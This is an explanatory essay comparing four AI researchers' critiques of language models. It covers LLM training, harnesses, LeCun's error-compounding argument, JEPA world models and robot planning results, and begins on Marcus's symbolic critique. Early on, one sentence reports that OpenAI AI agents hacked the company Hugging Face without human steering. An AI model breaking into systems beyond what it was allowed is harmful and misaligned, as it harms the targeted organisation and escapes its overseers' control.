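# What language models lack for human-level AI: LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Sutton compared

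## The four skeptics and the systems they criticise

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. LLMs run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their makers have improved them in large part by enlarging them. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave the reasoning for this in February 2026, when he returned to a hypothesis he had formed in 2017. It holds that ingenuity and new methods matter little, while computing power, data and the length of training matter a lot.

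Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, François Chollet and Richard Sutton are among the best-known researchers who doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI. Each thinks the models lack something different, and each wants to build a different kind of system.

The four skeptics are criticising systems more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Forlini (2026) recounts in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human steering them. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that players must work out as they go, the top models scored below 1% when the test came out in March, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in its standard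 setup.

### Who they are

LeCun's background is in neural networks. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional network, which is still used in phone cameras, medical scanners and driver-assistance systems, as Dina (2026) notes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to start its AI research laboratory and left in late 2025. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models", systems that predict what will happen, particularly after their own actions. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia and Jeff Bezos among the investors, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic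 Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Since January 2026 LeCun has also chaired the research board of Logical Intelligence, a start-up whose software checks proposed actions against constraints before a machine carries them out, as Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*.

Marcus is a cognitive scientist, now emeritus at the same university, who started out studying how children acquire language. He published a monograph on that subject in 1992 and has criticised neural networks ever since. Uber bought his first company, Geometric Intelligence, in 2016, and he co-founded the robotics firm Robust.AI in 2019. He is now mainly a public critic who writes a Substack newsletter, has published a book called *Taming Silicon Valley* and has appeared before the US Senate. His stake in the debate is mostly his record of predictions. In an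 interview with Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he traces talk of "diminishing returns" from language models back to his own 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

Chollet wrote Keras, a programming library that made neural networks much easier to build, and spent years as an engineer at Google before leaving in 2024. He has founded two organisations with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. They launched the first, ARC Prize, in June 2024, while Chollet was still at Google. It is now a non-profit foundation that publishes the ARC-AGI tests and pays prizes for progress on them. Chollet designs these tests, and the large AI companies cite them in their announcements. The second organisation, Ndea, is a company announced in January 2025. It works on program synthesis, which means searching for a program that reproduces a few given examples and then applying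 it to new cases. Chollet thinks the large AI companies neglect this method.

Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for that work. According to The Indian Express' *Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models*, he has held a professorship at the University of Alberta, led a DeepMind laboratory in Edmonton, and in September 2023 joined Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game developer John Carmack. In July 2026 he and a former student, Khurram Javed, announced Oak Lab, a Toronto company. Its long-term goal, also reported in Nichols (2026), *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, is an agent that learns constantly and runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that running a trillion-parameter agent on that little power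 is impossible with current technology.

Sutton also works with a non-profit, the Openmind Research Institute. He told reporters in July that fundraising for Oak Lab was going well but that no deal was final, according to the Chinese-language interview *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026). Some of his public statements are part of that fundraising. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he mentions that he had talked to the hosts that same day about investing.

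So three of the four have founded companies around what they say is missing. This is a reason to check their claims closely, but a weak reason to think they hold their opinions because of the money. LeCun was already saying that larger language models would not reach human level while he worked for Meta, which builds such models; Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes some of his talks and interviews from early 2025. Sutton took up reinforcement learning decades before anyone offered him venture capital for it. Marcus also sees a financial motive in the AI companies' position. According to Infobae, he told an interviewer in November 2026 that they cling to the story of ever larger models partly because a simple story makes it easier to raise money.

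### How a language model works

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The calculation depends on the network's weights, billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next.

The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the token that really followed, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the true token more probable. The quantity it tries to make small, averaged over all positions in the text, is

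$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the network gave it. Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty (with natural logarithms) is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. To keep the penalty low across billions of sentences the network has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of what people know about the world, although nobody enters any of it by hand. Once training is over, the network produces text by repetition: the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

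A model at this stage continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with a second exam question instead of an answer. Developers therefore train the model further, in two main ways. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards answers with a high predicted rating. In the second, the model makes many attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or code with tests. A program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. Models with this training often generate long intermediate working before answering.

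Both methods are usually forms of reinforcement learning, Sutton's field. A finished model still predicts the next token at each step, but its behaviour now comes partly from the text it learned to imitate and partly from trial and error on tasks that developers chose.

After training, the developer normally freezes the weights. What a model receives during use goes into its context, the run of tokens it is currently processing, which includes the user's question, any documents and its own output so far. Context can change the next prediction drastically, but it doesn't change the weights. Javed said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that more context changes the state of the model, and that the model has already learned how to respond to such states but learns nothing new. When a chatbot "remembers" a user's name from last week, it is usually because software saved a note and pasted it into the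 new context. One exception Javed names is the code-completion model of the programming tool Cursor. The company updates that model's weights after release, but it does so in batches of data from many users at once, and the model does not learn one user's habits as that user works.

The software that does the pasting is part of the harness, the ordinary code that surrounds a model, manages its context, calls its tools and determines what happens next. A model and its harness make up an agent. Infobae compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness is outside and reads each slip, runs the errand and controls which information goes back in.

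An example shows how the model and the harness divide the work. A user asks when Albert Einstein was born and died, and how many days he lived. The model generates the dates, 14 March 1879 and 18 April 1955, from its weights alone, because they occur often in its training text. It then generates a line of code that subtracts one date from the other. The harness recognises the code, runs it, and adds the result, 27,793, to the context. The model continues from this longer text and generates a sentence with the right number. Its weights don't change during this process, so the number is gone in a new conversation unless the harness has saved it.

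Harnesses have grown large. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files, none of which contained the model. According to Infobae, researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London estimated that 98.4% of this code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Line count is a poor measure of how much the model contributes, since that contribution is in its weights. But the size of the harness does explain why people can disagree about whether a language model achieved a product's results. The four skeptics do not all agree on where the language model ends and the rest of the system begins.

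### What would count as human-level AI

The four share no definition of the goal.

LeCun rejects the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because he considers human intelligence itself "quite specialized". In a talk that Language Log transcribed, he calls instead for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, remember, plan, reason and are controllable by design. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, where pursuing a goal means maximising expected total reward over time, a formula that the blogger galtay quotes in notes on one of Sutton's talks. Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge and experience it uses. Marcus wants reliable, flexible competence. The test he described to Hoffmann is whether a system can watch a film that is not in its training data and explain the characters'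 motives as dependably as an average viewer.

The four skeptics set different standards for human-level AI. A model with frozen weights that did nearly all office work without serious mistakes, after training on millions of examples of each kind of task, would go a long way towards satisfying Marcus. It could still score badly by Chollet's measure because it needed so many examples, and Sutton would object that it stopped learning on the day of its release. LeCun would want to know whether it can predict what happens when a robot pushes a glass towards the edge of a table. A claim that human-level AI has arrived, or that it remains far off, therefore means little until the reader knows which standard the writer is using.

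### Diagnosis, remedy and forecast

Each skeptic offers a diagnosis of what language models lack, a remedy he would build instead, and a forecast of what he expects to happen and when. LeCun gave all three in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. He said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, that AI needs learned world models for planning, and that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

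| | Diagnosis: what language models lack | Remedy: what to build |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of how the world responds to actions | World models learned from video and other sensory data, used for planning |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules that hold beyond the training data | Hybrids of neural networks and classical symbolic AI |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of skills that are new to the system | Program synthesis guided by neural networks |
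| Sutton | Goals, and learning that continues during use | Reinforcement-learning agents that learn from their own experience |

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models and welcomes his interest in world models, but expects the new company to fail. A diagnosis can also be right when the forecast is wrong, for instance if engineers supply the missing ingredient sooner than the skeptic expected, perhaps in the harness. Researchers can already test a diagnosis with experiments on existing models, but to test a remedy, somebody has to build it and show that it does better.

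The forecasts are the weakest part of the skeptics' case, because most are too vague to be proved wrong. LeCun made one of the firmer ones in September 2026, when he said that AI superior to humans will probably emerge one day but not within the next three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Sutton, in the interview with 金, cited 2040 as the industry's median estimate for general intelligence and added that it could come ten years earlier or twenty years later. Marcus told Hoffmann that a better idea might turn up tomorrow or take a decade or more, which rules out almost nothing. Chollet's best-known remark about timing is about the past. He said on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a remark Afifi-Sabet reprinted in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François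 Chollet*. No later event can confirm or refute it, because it compares the actual course of research with one that never took place.

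## World models and planning: LeCun's diagnosis

LeCun makes several independent claims against language models. He argues that a system that writes one token at a time drifts into error, that text holds too little data to teach a machine how the world works, and that a system that learned from video by predicting every pixel would waste effort on details nobody can predict. He concludes that AI needs a world model, learned mostly from sensory data, in which it can simulate actions before taking them. The claim about drifting into error is the best known of the three, but also the weakest.

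### Do errors compound?

A language model is autoregressive, which means that each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. In slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, LeCun turned this into a formula. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, and no later token can bring the answer back, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

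$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) is correct about 37% of the time. At 1,000 tokens the figure is 0.004%, or one answer in 23,000. Better training makes $e$ smaller, but if $e$ stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. Suppose the system catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors. The rate of lasting errors drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is now correct about 90% of the time, although the model makes errors just as often as before. The probability still falls exponentially with length, and at 10,000 tokens it is back to 37%. Repairing errors at this fixed rate makes the workable length a hundred times greater, but still limited.

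Errors in real text are not independent either, which can help or hurt. Early chatbots that annotated chess games would sometimes write that a player had captured the queen when nobody had. Chess books seldom contain that kind of mistake, so the model had to continue a text unlike its training data. It went on as if the capture had happened, and so one error made the next more likely. But most tokens can't do much damage. If only 20 tokens out of 1,000 are decisions that could ruin the answer, and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the probability that none of them goes wrong is about 82%.

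Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, treats this as an empirical question. If a formula with recoverable errors fits real systems better, LeCun's algebra is still correct, but his formula does not describe those systems.

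There are good reasons to expect language models to recover from their mistakes. A model trained only to imitate finished text has seen few examples of writers noticing and correcting a mistake, because writers delete their mistakes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes successful attempts more probable, including some in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it. When a test fails, a harness can also add the error message to the context so that the model can try again. Long intermediate working tends to improve final answers, which is why developers let models produce it. If LeCun's formula described these systems, longer working would make the answers worse.

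A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, contains a version of the argument that does not assume independence. Suppose the model's distribution over texts differs at all from the distribution of human text, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Then nearly all long texts that the model generates are far less probable, as human text, than typical human writing, and the gap grows exponentially with length. This argument is mathematically sounder, but it does not prove that the texts contain errors, because a correct proof in strange wording is also very improbable as human text.

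The formula gives good reason to worry about long tasks in which the system gets no signal that it has gone wrong, but it doesn't show that language models are doomed.

### Text against eyesight

LeCun's second claim concerns data. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, as Dina reports, he said that small children find out more about the world just by looking around than any chatbot gets from the whole of the internet's text. The arithmetic he uses for this goes as follows. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, roughly one byte for each of their two million fibres. That makes

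$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or $6 \times 10^{13}$ bytes at about three bytes per token. A person would need many lifetimes to read that much, yet a young child has already taken in about twice as many bytes through the eyes alone.

The obvious objection is that a byte of vision holds less useful information than a byte of text, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes by this count but learns almost nothing. People who write have already left out most of what they saw and kept what seemed worth telling.

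LeCun answers that this kind of learning depends on redundancy. A network that learns by predicting the hidden parts of its input can succeed only if the visible parts carry information about the hidden ones. Random bytes have no redundancy, so nobody can learn anything from them.

He is right about that, but his answer shows only that video can teach. To compare the child's bytes with the chatbot's, he would also have to show that a byte of video teaches about as much as a byte of text, and he hasn't. His own research is evidence against relying on quantity alone. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but the model can do very little of what a four-year-old does.

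One difference is that children act. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun describes how infants of about eight months throw their toys from a highchair and watch them fall, which is how they experiment with gravity. Internet videos show a model what other people did, but not what would have happened if they had done something else.

The part of the data argument that holds up is about what text leaves out. People rarely write down how a full cup behaves when someone tilts it, because every reader knows. Eric Xing, who leads a competing world-model project in Abu Dhabi, makes the same point when he says that nobody learns to swim from theory, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). This is a good reason to doubt that text alone will produce a capable robot, but a weaker reason to doubt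 that it can produce a capable programmer or mathematician, since much of what they need to know is written down. Sight in particular cannot be essential to intelligence, because people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

### Predicting pixels

Since video is so rich, developers might train models on it as they do on text, by predicting what comes next. LeCun tried to do this for at least ten years before language models took off. He told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

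LeCun attributes the difference to the number of possible outcomes. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens and can assign a probability to each one. The number of possible colour images of just 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each image. A network trained to minimise squared error when predicting a single next frame does best by averaging all the frames that might follow, which produces a blurred image.

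Most of this uncertainty is also about details that don't matter. Assran and colleagues give the example of every blade of grass in a field and every leaf on a tree. A model penalised for each wrong pixel spends much of its capacity on these details. LeCun's favourite comparison is with physics. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity, and leaves out the positions of the molecules, which no one could measure. In his view, intelligence consists largely of finding descriptions like this, which drop what is unpredictable and keep what is useful.

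Not everyone who builds world models agrees with LeCun. Modern video generators avoid the list of probabilities by generating one plausible future at a time. Xing's PAN 2, released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation, as LeCun recommends, but then reconstructs the video from it. According to WAM, PAN 2's makers want this step because it lets them check the prediction against what really happens. This is reasonable, since a prediction is hard to inspect when it exists only as an internal representation. Whether reconstructing the video is worthwhile depends on what the system is for, and some evidence supports LeCun's approach for robot control.

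### JEPA and the problem of collapse

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a learned summary of the missing or future input instead of the input itself.

Take a video in which a ball rolls across a room. Call the frames that the system sees $x$ and the later frames $y$. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns $x$ into a list of numbers $E(x)$, its representation. The same encoder, or a close copy, turns $y$ into $E(y)$. A second network, the predictor $P$, receives $E(x)$ and, if the system is to learn about actions, the action $a$ that took place in between. From these it computes a guess at $E(y)$. The loss that training tries to reduce is the distance between the guess and the real thing:

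$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2.$$

This formula doesn't include pixels, so if leaves are moving outside the window, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving them out of the representation and keeping the ball's position and speed.

But the encoder can also leave out the ball. If it turns every input into the same list of numbers, say all zeros, the predictor can output that list every time and the loss will be exactly zero, even though the representation contains no information about the input. This is called representation collapse, and much of the research on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

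Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, do it by adding one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \, \text{SIGReg}(Z).$$

Here $Z$ is the collection of representations in a batch of training examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. SIGReg measures how far the representations are from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a normal distribution. By a known theorem, if the projections onto every possible direction are normal, the full distribution is normal too. A collapsed encoder maps every input to the same point, so it fails the test in every direction and receives a large penalty. To satisfy both terms, the encoder has to spread the representations of different inputs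 apart while keeping them predictable.

V-JEPA 2 uses an older trick. The target $E(y)$ comes from a second encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training doesn't adjust this copy to reduce the loss, so the target can't simply move to meet the prediction. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why, since the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

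Preventing total collapse does not settle which information the encoder should keep. JEPA drops what it can't predict, but sometimes the unpredictable part matters most. A driver can't foresee whether the car ahead will turn left or right, but should prepare for both. A predictor that gives a single answer has to predict something between the two. For such cases, LeCun's original proposal includes an extra variable that selects one of several possible futures, and *VJEPA* (2026) makes the predictor output a probability distribution. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far verified VJEPA only in theory and in toy experiments.

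### Planning with a world model

For planning, a world model has to predict the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action, as LeCun put it in his lecture at Brown University. With such a predictor a machine can plan by model-predictive control, a method that engineers have used for decades:

1. Encode the current situation as a state $s_0$.
2. Propose a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$, where $H$ is the planning horizon.
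3. Run the world model forward, $s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$, to get the states the actions would lead to.
4. Score the sequence by adding up a cost over those states, $J = \sum_{t=1}^{H} C(s_t)$. The cost might be the distance from the goal plus a penalty for getting too close to a person.
5. Search for the sequence with the lowest total cost.
6. Carry out the first action or the first few, look at what happened, and start again.

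A common search method is to try several hundred random sequences, keep the best, draw new ones that resemble them, and repeat this about ten times.

Planning appeals to LeCun because it lets a system handle situations it has never encountered. He told Manyika that developers have to train a language model for every kind of situation it may encounter, and that there will always be a long tail of questions they didn't think of. A planner works out what to do when the situation arises, and needs only a world model that is accurate in that situation and an objective function that describes the desired outcome.

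"There's no search in a pure LLM," he says in the same conversation. He adds that some current systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and that these are no longer pure LLMs. This concession limits his diagnosis, because most of the products that people now call language models have some search or checking around them. He objects only that their search is primitive, because it runs over strings of tokens and not over abstract states. That may matter a great deal for a robot, but it is less clear why it should matter for a proof or a program, since the finished product is a string of tokens that a computer can check.

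Compounding error is also a problem for LeCun's design. In step 3 the world model feeds each prediction into the next, so it is autoregressive too. Assran and colleagues list the accumulation of errors among the limits of V-JEPA 2, and Maes and colleagues report the same of their model. The remedy in both cases is step 6, in which the system acts briefly, looks again, and replaces the predicted state with a fresh observation. A programming agent does much the same when it runs its code after every change. Outside feedback keeps errors from accumulating in either design, so LeCun's formula gives no reason to prefer one. His planner does have an advantage where a mistake would be harmful or irreversible, because it can reject a bad action before taking it.

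### The architecture of 2022

LeCun set out the complete design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The planner has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts how that state will change and estimates information that perception misses. The cost module assigns each state a cost. Its designers write one fixed part, which could include the machine's equivalent of pain or a rule against hurting people. The other part, the critic, is trainable and learns to estimate future costs. The actor proposes actions and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for example by setting which information perception should extract.

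The system has a slow mode, which runs the full planning loop, and a fast mode, in which the actor responds directly to what it perceives, as an experienced driver does. Plans from the slow mode can be used to train the fast one, so that a skill that at first takes deliberation becomes routine.

The paper also proposes a hierarchical JEPA, which would stack several world models. The lower ones would make detailed predictions about the next moments, and the higher ones would make vaguer predictions about the more distant future. In lectures, LeCun often illustrates hierarchical planning with a trip from New York to Paris. Deciding to fly makes getting to the airport a subgoal, which in turn makes finding a taxi a subgoal. The traveller has to think about muscle movements, such as standing up, only at the lowest level.

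In 2022 this was a blueprint with no results attached. Researchers have since built parts of it.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2 is the largest test so far of whether the idea works outside a simulator. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of about one billion parameters on the million hours of video, without any action data, by having it predict the representations of masked regions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The recordings included both successes and failures, with no labels to distinguish them. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

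The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, without training it on the tasks. The robot received a photograph of the desired result, and the planner searched for actions that would bring the predicted representation close to the photograph's. They compared the model with Octo, which learns to imitate human operators. Octo had been trained on over a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the collection from which their own 62 hours came.

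| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure is an average over 20 attempts, ten in each of two laboratories. With so few attempts, a score of 80% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%, so the figures are only rough estimates. But the lead over Octo on most tasks is too large to be luck, and it supports LeCun's claim that a planner can work in places it has not trained for.

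The researchers also tested the claim about pixels by giving the same planning job to Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had trained further on the robot data. Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the JEPA team ran both systems and, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before. *From Generation to Simulation* cites a separate study that supports the same claim. That study examined the internal representations of several video models and found that training by prediction, rather than by reconstruction, made those representations informative about actions.

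In the comparison with Cosmos, the robot planned only one action ahead, a movement of at most 13 centimetres. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore planned the stages of the task, and the robot found the movements between them. Of the components in the 2022 design, V-JEPA 2-AC has perception, a world model, a simple actor and a very simple cost module. It has no critic, and the researchers did the configurator's job by hand. They also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked, because the model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move.

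The model was also limited in predicting people's actions. In a test with videos of people cooking, it had to predict which action would begin one second later. The right answer was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. That was 44% better than the previous best system, but accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

### The results of 2026

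Since then, researchers have worked on making JEPA simpler to train and on building the hierarchy. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has only 15 million parameters and learns directly from pixels on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It chooses its actions up to 48 times faster than a comparable system built on a large ready-made image encoder. Researchers can now repeat such experiments without much computing power, but the tasks were small simulated ones, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning results of earlier JEPA systems "promising yet still limited". In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) argued that a batch of papers from LeCun's circle supported his choice of what to predict and showed that current models remain brittle.

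The strongest and most recent result comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMI Labs and several universities. It builds the hierarchy that LeCun sketched in 2022 by adding levels on top of LeWorldModel. Each level has its own representation and predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below. This time no human supplies the intermediate goals. The top level searches for a coarse route to the goal, and the first state on that route becomes the subgoal of the next level down. That level plans a finer route to its subgoal, and so on until the bottom level produces movements.

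In one test, a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. LeWorldModel on its own reached the goal in 18% of attempts. Using two levels raised this to 39%, and using three raised it to 73%, with less computation for planning. The researchers found that the higher levels had discarded information about the legs, which swing back and forth too fast to predict far ahead, and kept the robot's position in the maze, although no one had specified what to keep. This is a small working example of what LeCun means by abstraction.

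Two further experiments help explain the gain by showing that the robot needed both longer steps and more abstract representations. When all levels shared one representation and differed only in step length, the three-level model did little more than half as well. When the bottom level planned alone but measured its distance from the goal in a higher level's representation, the three-level model succeeded only about 22% of the time.

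The hierarchy did not help on every task. In the manipulation tasks, where everything moves at a similar speed, the higher levels dropped very little detail. On the task with the T-shaped block, a three-level hierarchy did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train the upper levels properly.

Real video caused a more basic problem. The researchers used a large collection of robot recordings in which the room, the lighting and the objects change from one clip to the next. Even with SIGReg, the model failed completely without an extra loss term. The encoder had learned another shortcut. It recorded which room it was in, which is easy to predict because the room stays the same throughout a clip, and ignored the robot. Since the clips came from many rooms, the representations were still well spread out, so SIGReg didn't penalize them. The extra term requires the model to work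 out, from two successive states, which action led from one to the other, and it can't do that without keeping track of the arm. With this addition, the two-level system planned paths closer to a human operator's than the one-level system did. But this comparison used recordings, and the researchers name control of a physical robot as the next step.

These systems are still far from human planning. A person who decides to tidy a kitchen understands the request in words, chooses what to do first, and changes the plan when a glass breaks. V-JEPA 2-AC moved one object at a time towards a goal shown in a photograph. H-JEPA finds its own subgoals, but so far only in mazes and on simulated tabletops, and it also needs a picture of the goal. AMI Labs does not claim to have gone further. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company is still researching and building, and gave no product plans or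 dates, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026), citing TechCrunch.

The experiments support LeCun's remedy in robotics, where predicting representations has beaten both imitation and video generation on simple tasks. They are much weaker evidence for his claim about language models. None of them compares a JEPA planner with a language-model agent on a task that both could attempt, and none involves programming, mathematics or other work where language models have made the most progress.

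## Symbols and explicit reasoning: Marcus's diagnosis

Gary Marcus's criticism of neural networks predates language models, and he has changed it very little. He argues that a network can learn to give the right answers for inputs like those in its training data without learning the rule that makes them right, which he described to Hoffmann as the difference between approximating a function and learning it. He set out the argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a book about what a human mind must contain, and has since applied it to each new kind of network.

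### Three things a mind needs

Marcus says in the book that a mind must be able to perform operations over variables, which are placeholders that a rule treats alike whatever fills them. English speakers form "walking" from "walk" by adding "-ing", and the same rule works for a new verb. In *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of the book, he explains that someone who coins the verb "outgorbachev" for what Yeltsin did to Gorbachev can immediately form "outgorbacheving". A memorised table of verb forms wouldn't help, because the new verb isn't in it.

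A mind also needs structured representations, in which parts combine into units that can themselves become parts of something larger. A listener knows that "the key to the drawer of the desk" refers to a key because she groups the words correctly, and she can do the same if the speaker adds "in the hall". Computers use the same kind of structure to store folders inside folders.

The last requirement is to keep records of individuals, separate from knowledge about kinds. Someone who knows a great deal about mugs still can't tell which of two identical mugs on the table is his unless he has kept track of where he put it. A database keeps track of individuals by storing a separate record for each customer, even if two customers have the same name.

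Marcus allows that neural networks can have these abilities, since brains are networks of neurons and he thinks brains have all three. He rejects the theory that minds can work without any symbols or rules. He says that a network that copies its input perfectly implements a rule. This makes his position more moderate than its reputation, but also harder to refute, because he can count a network that succeeds as one that manipulates symbols.

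### The network that answered 1110

In Marcus's best-known example, a person sees that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000. Asked what goes with 1111, almost everyone answers 1111. A simple network that Marcus trained on numbers ending in 0 generally answered 1110.

The network has one input node and one output node for each digit, with a layer of hidden nodes in between. Backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, changes the weight of the connection from node $i$ to node $j$ by

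$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_j \, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of the node the connection comes from, $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the node it leads to, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so for that node $x_i = 0$ and the connections leaving it never change. On the output side, the weights leading into a node depend on the error at that node alone. The last output node gets the right answer every time by producing 0, and nothing that the other three output nodes learn about copying carries over to it. Marcus calls this training independence. The network has learned something about each digit separately, and has not learned that the output equals the input.

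He stresses that the network's answer is not a mathematical mistake. The probability of a final 1 in its training data is zero, so 1110 is a legitimate conclusion, though people draw a different one.

Two further simulations show that the problem is wider than one unused node. Marcus trained a network to invert numbers (turning 1110 into 0001) on all 16 possible inputs, including those ending in 1. He then trained it to copy numbers, but only ones ending in 0, and it still could not copy 1111. He also trained a sentence-predicting network with one node per word on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", people continue with "blicket", but the network did not.

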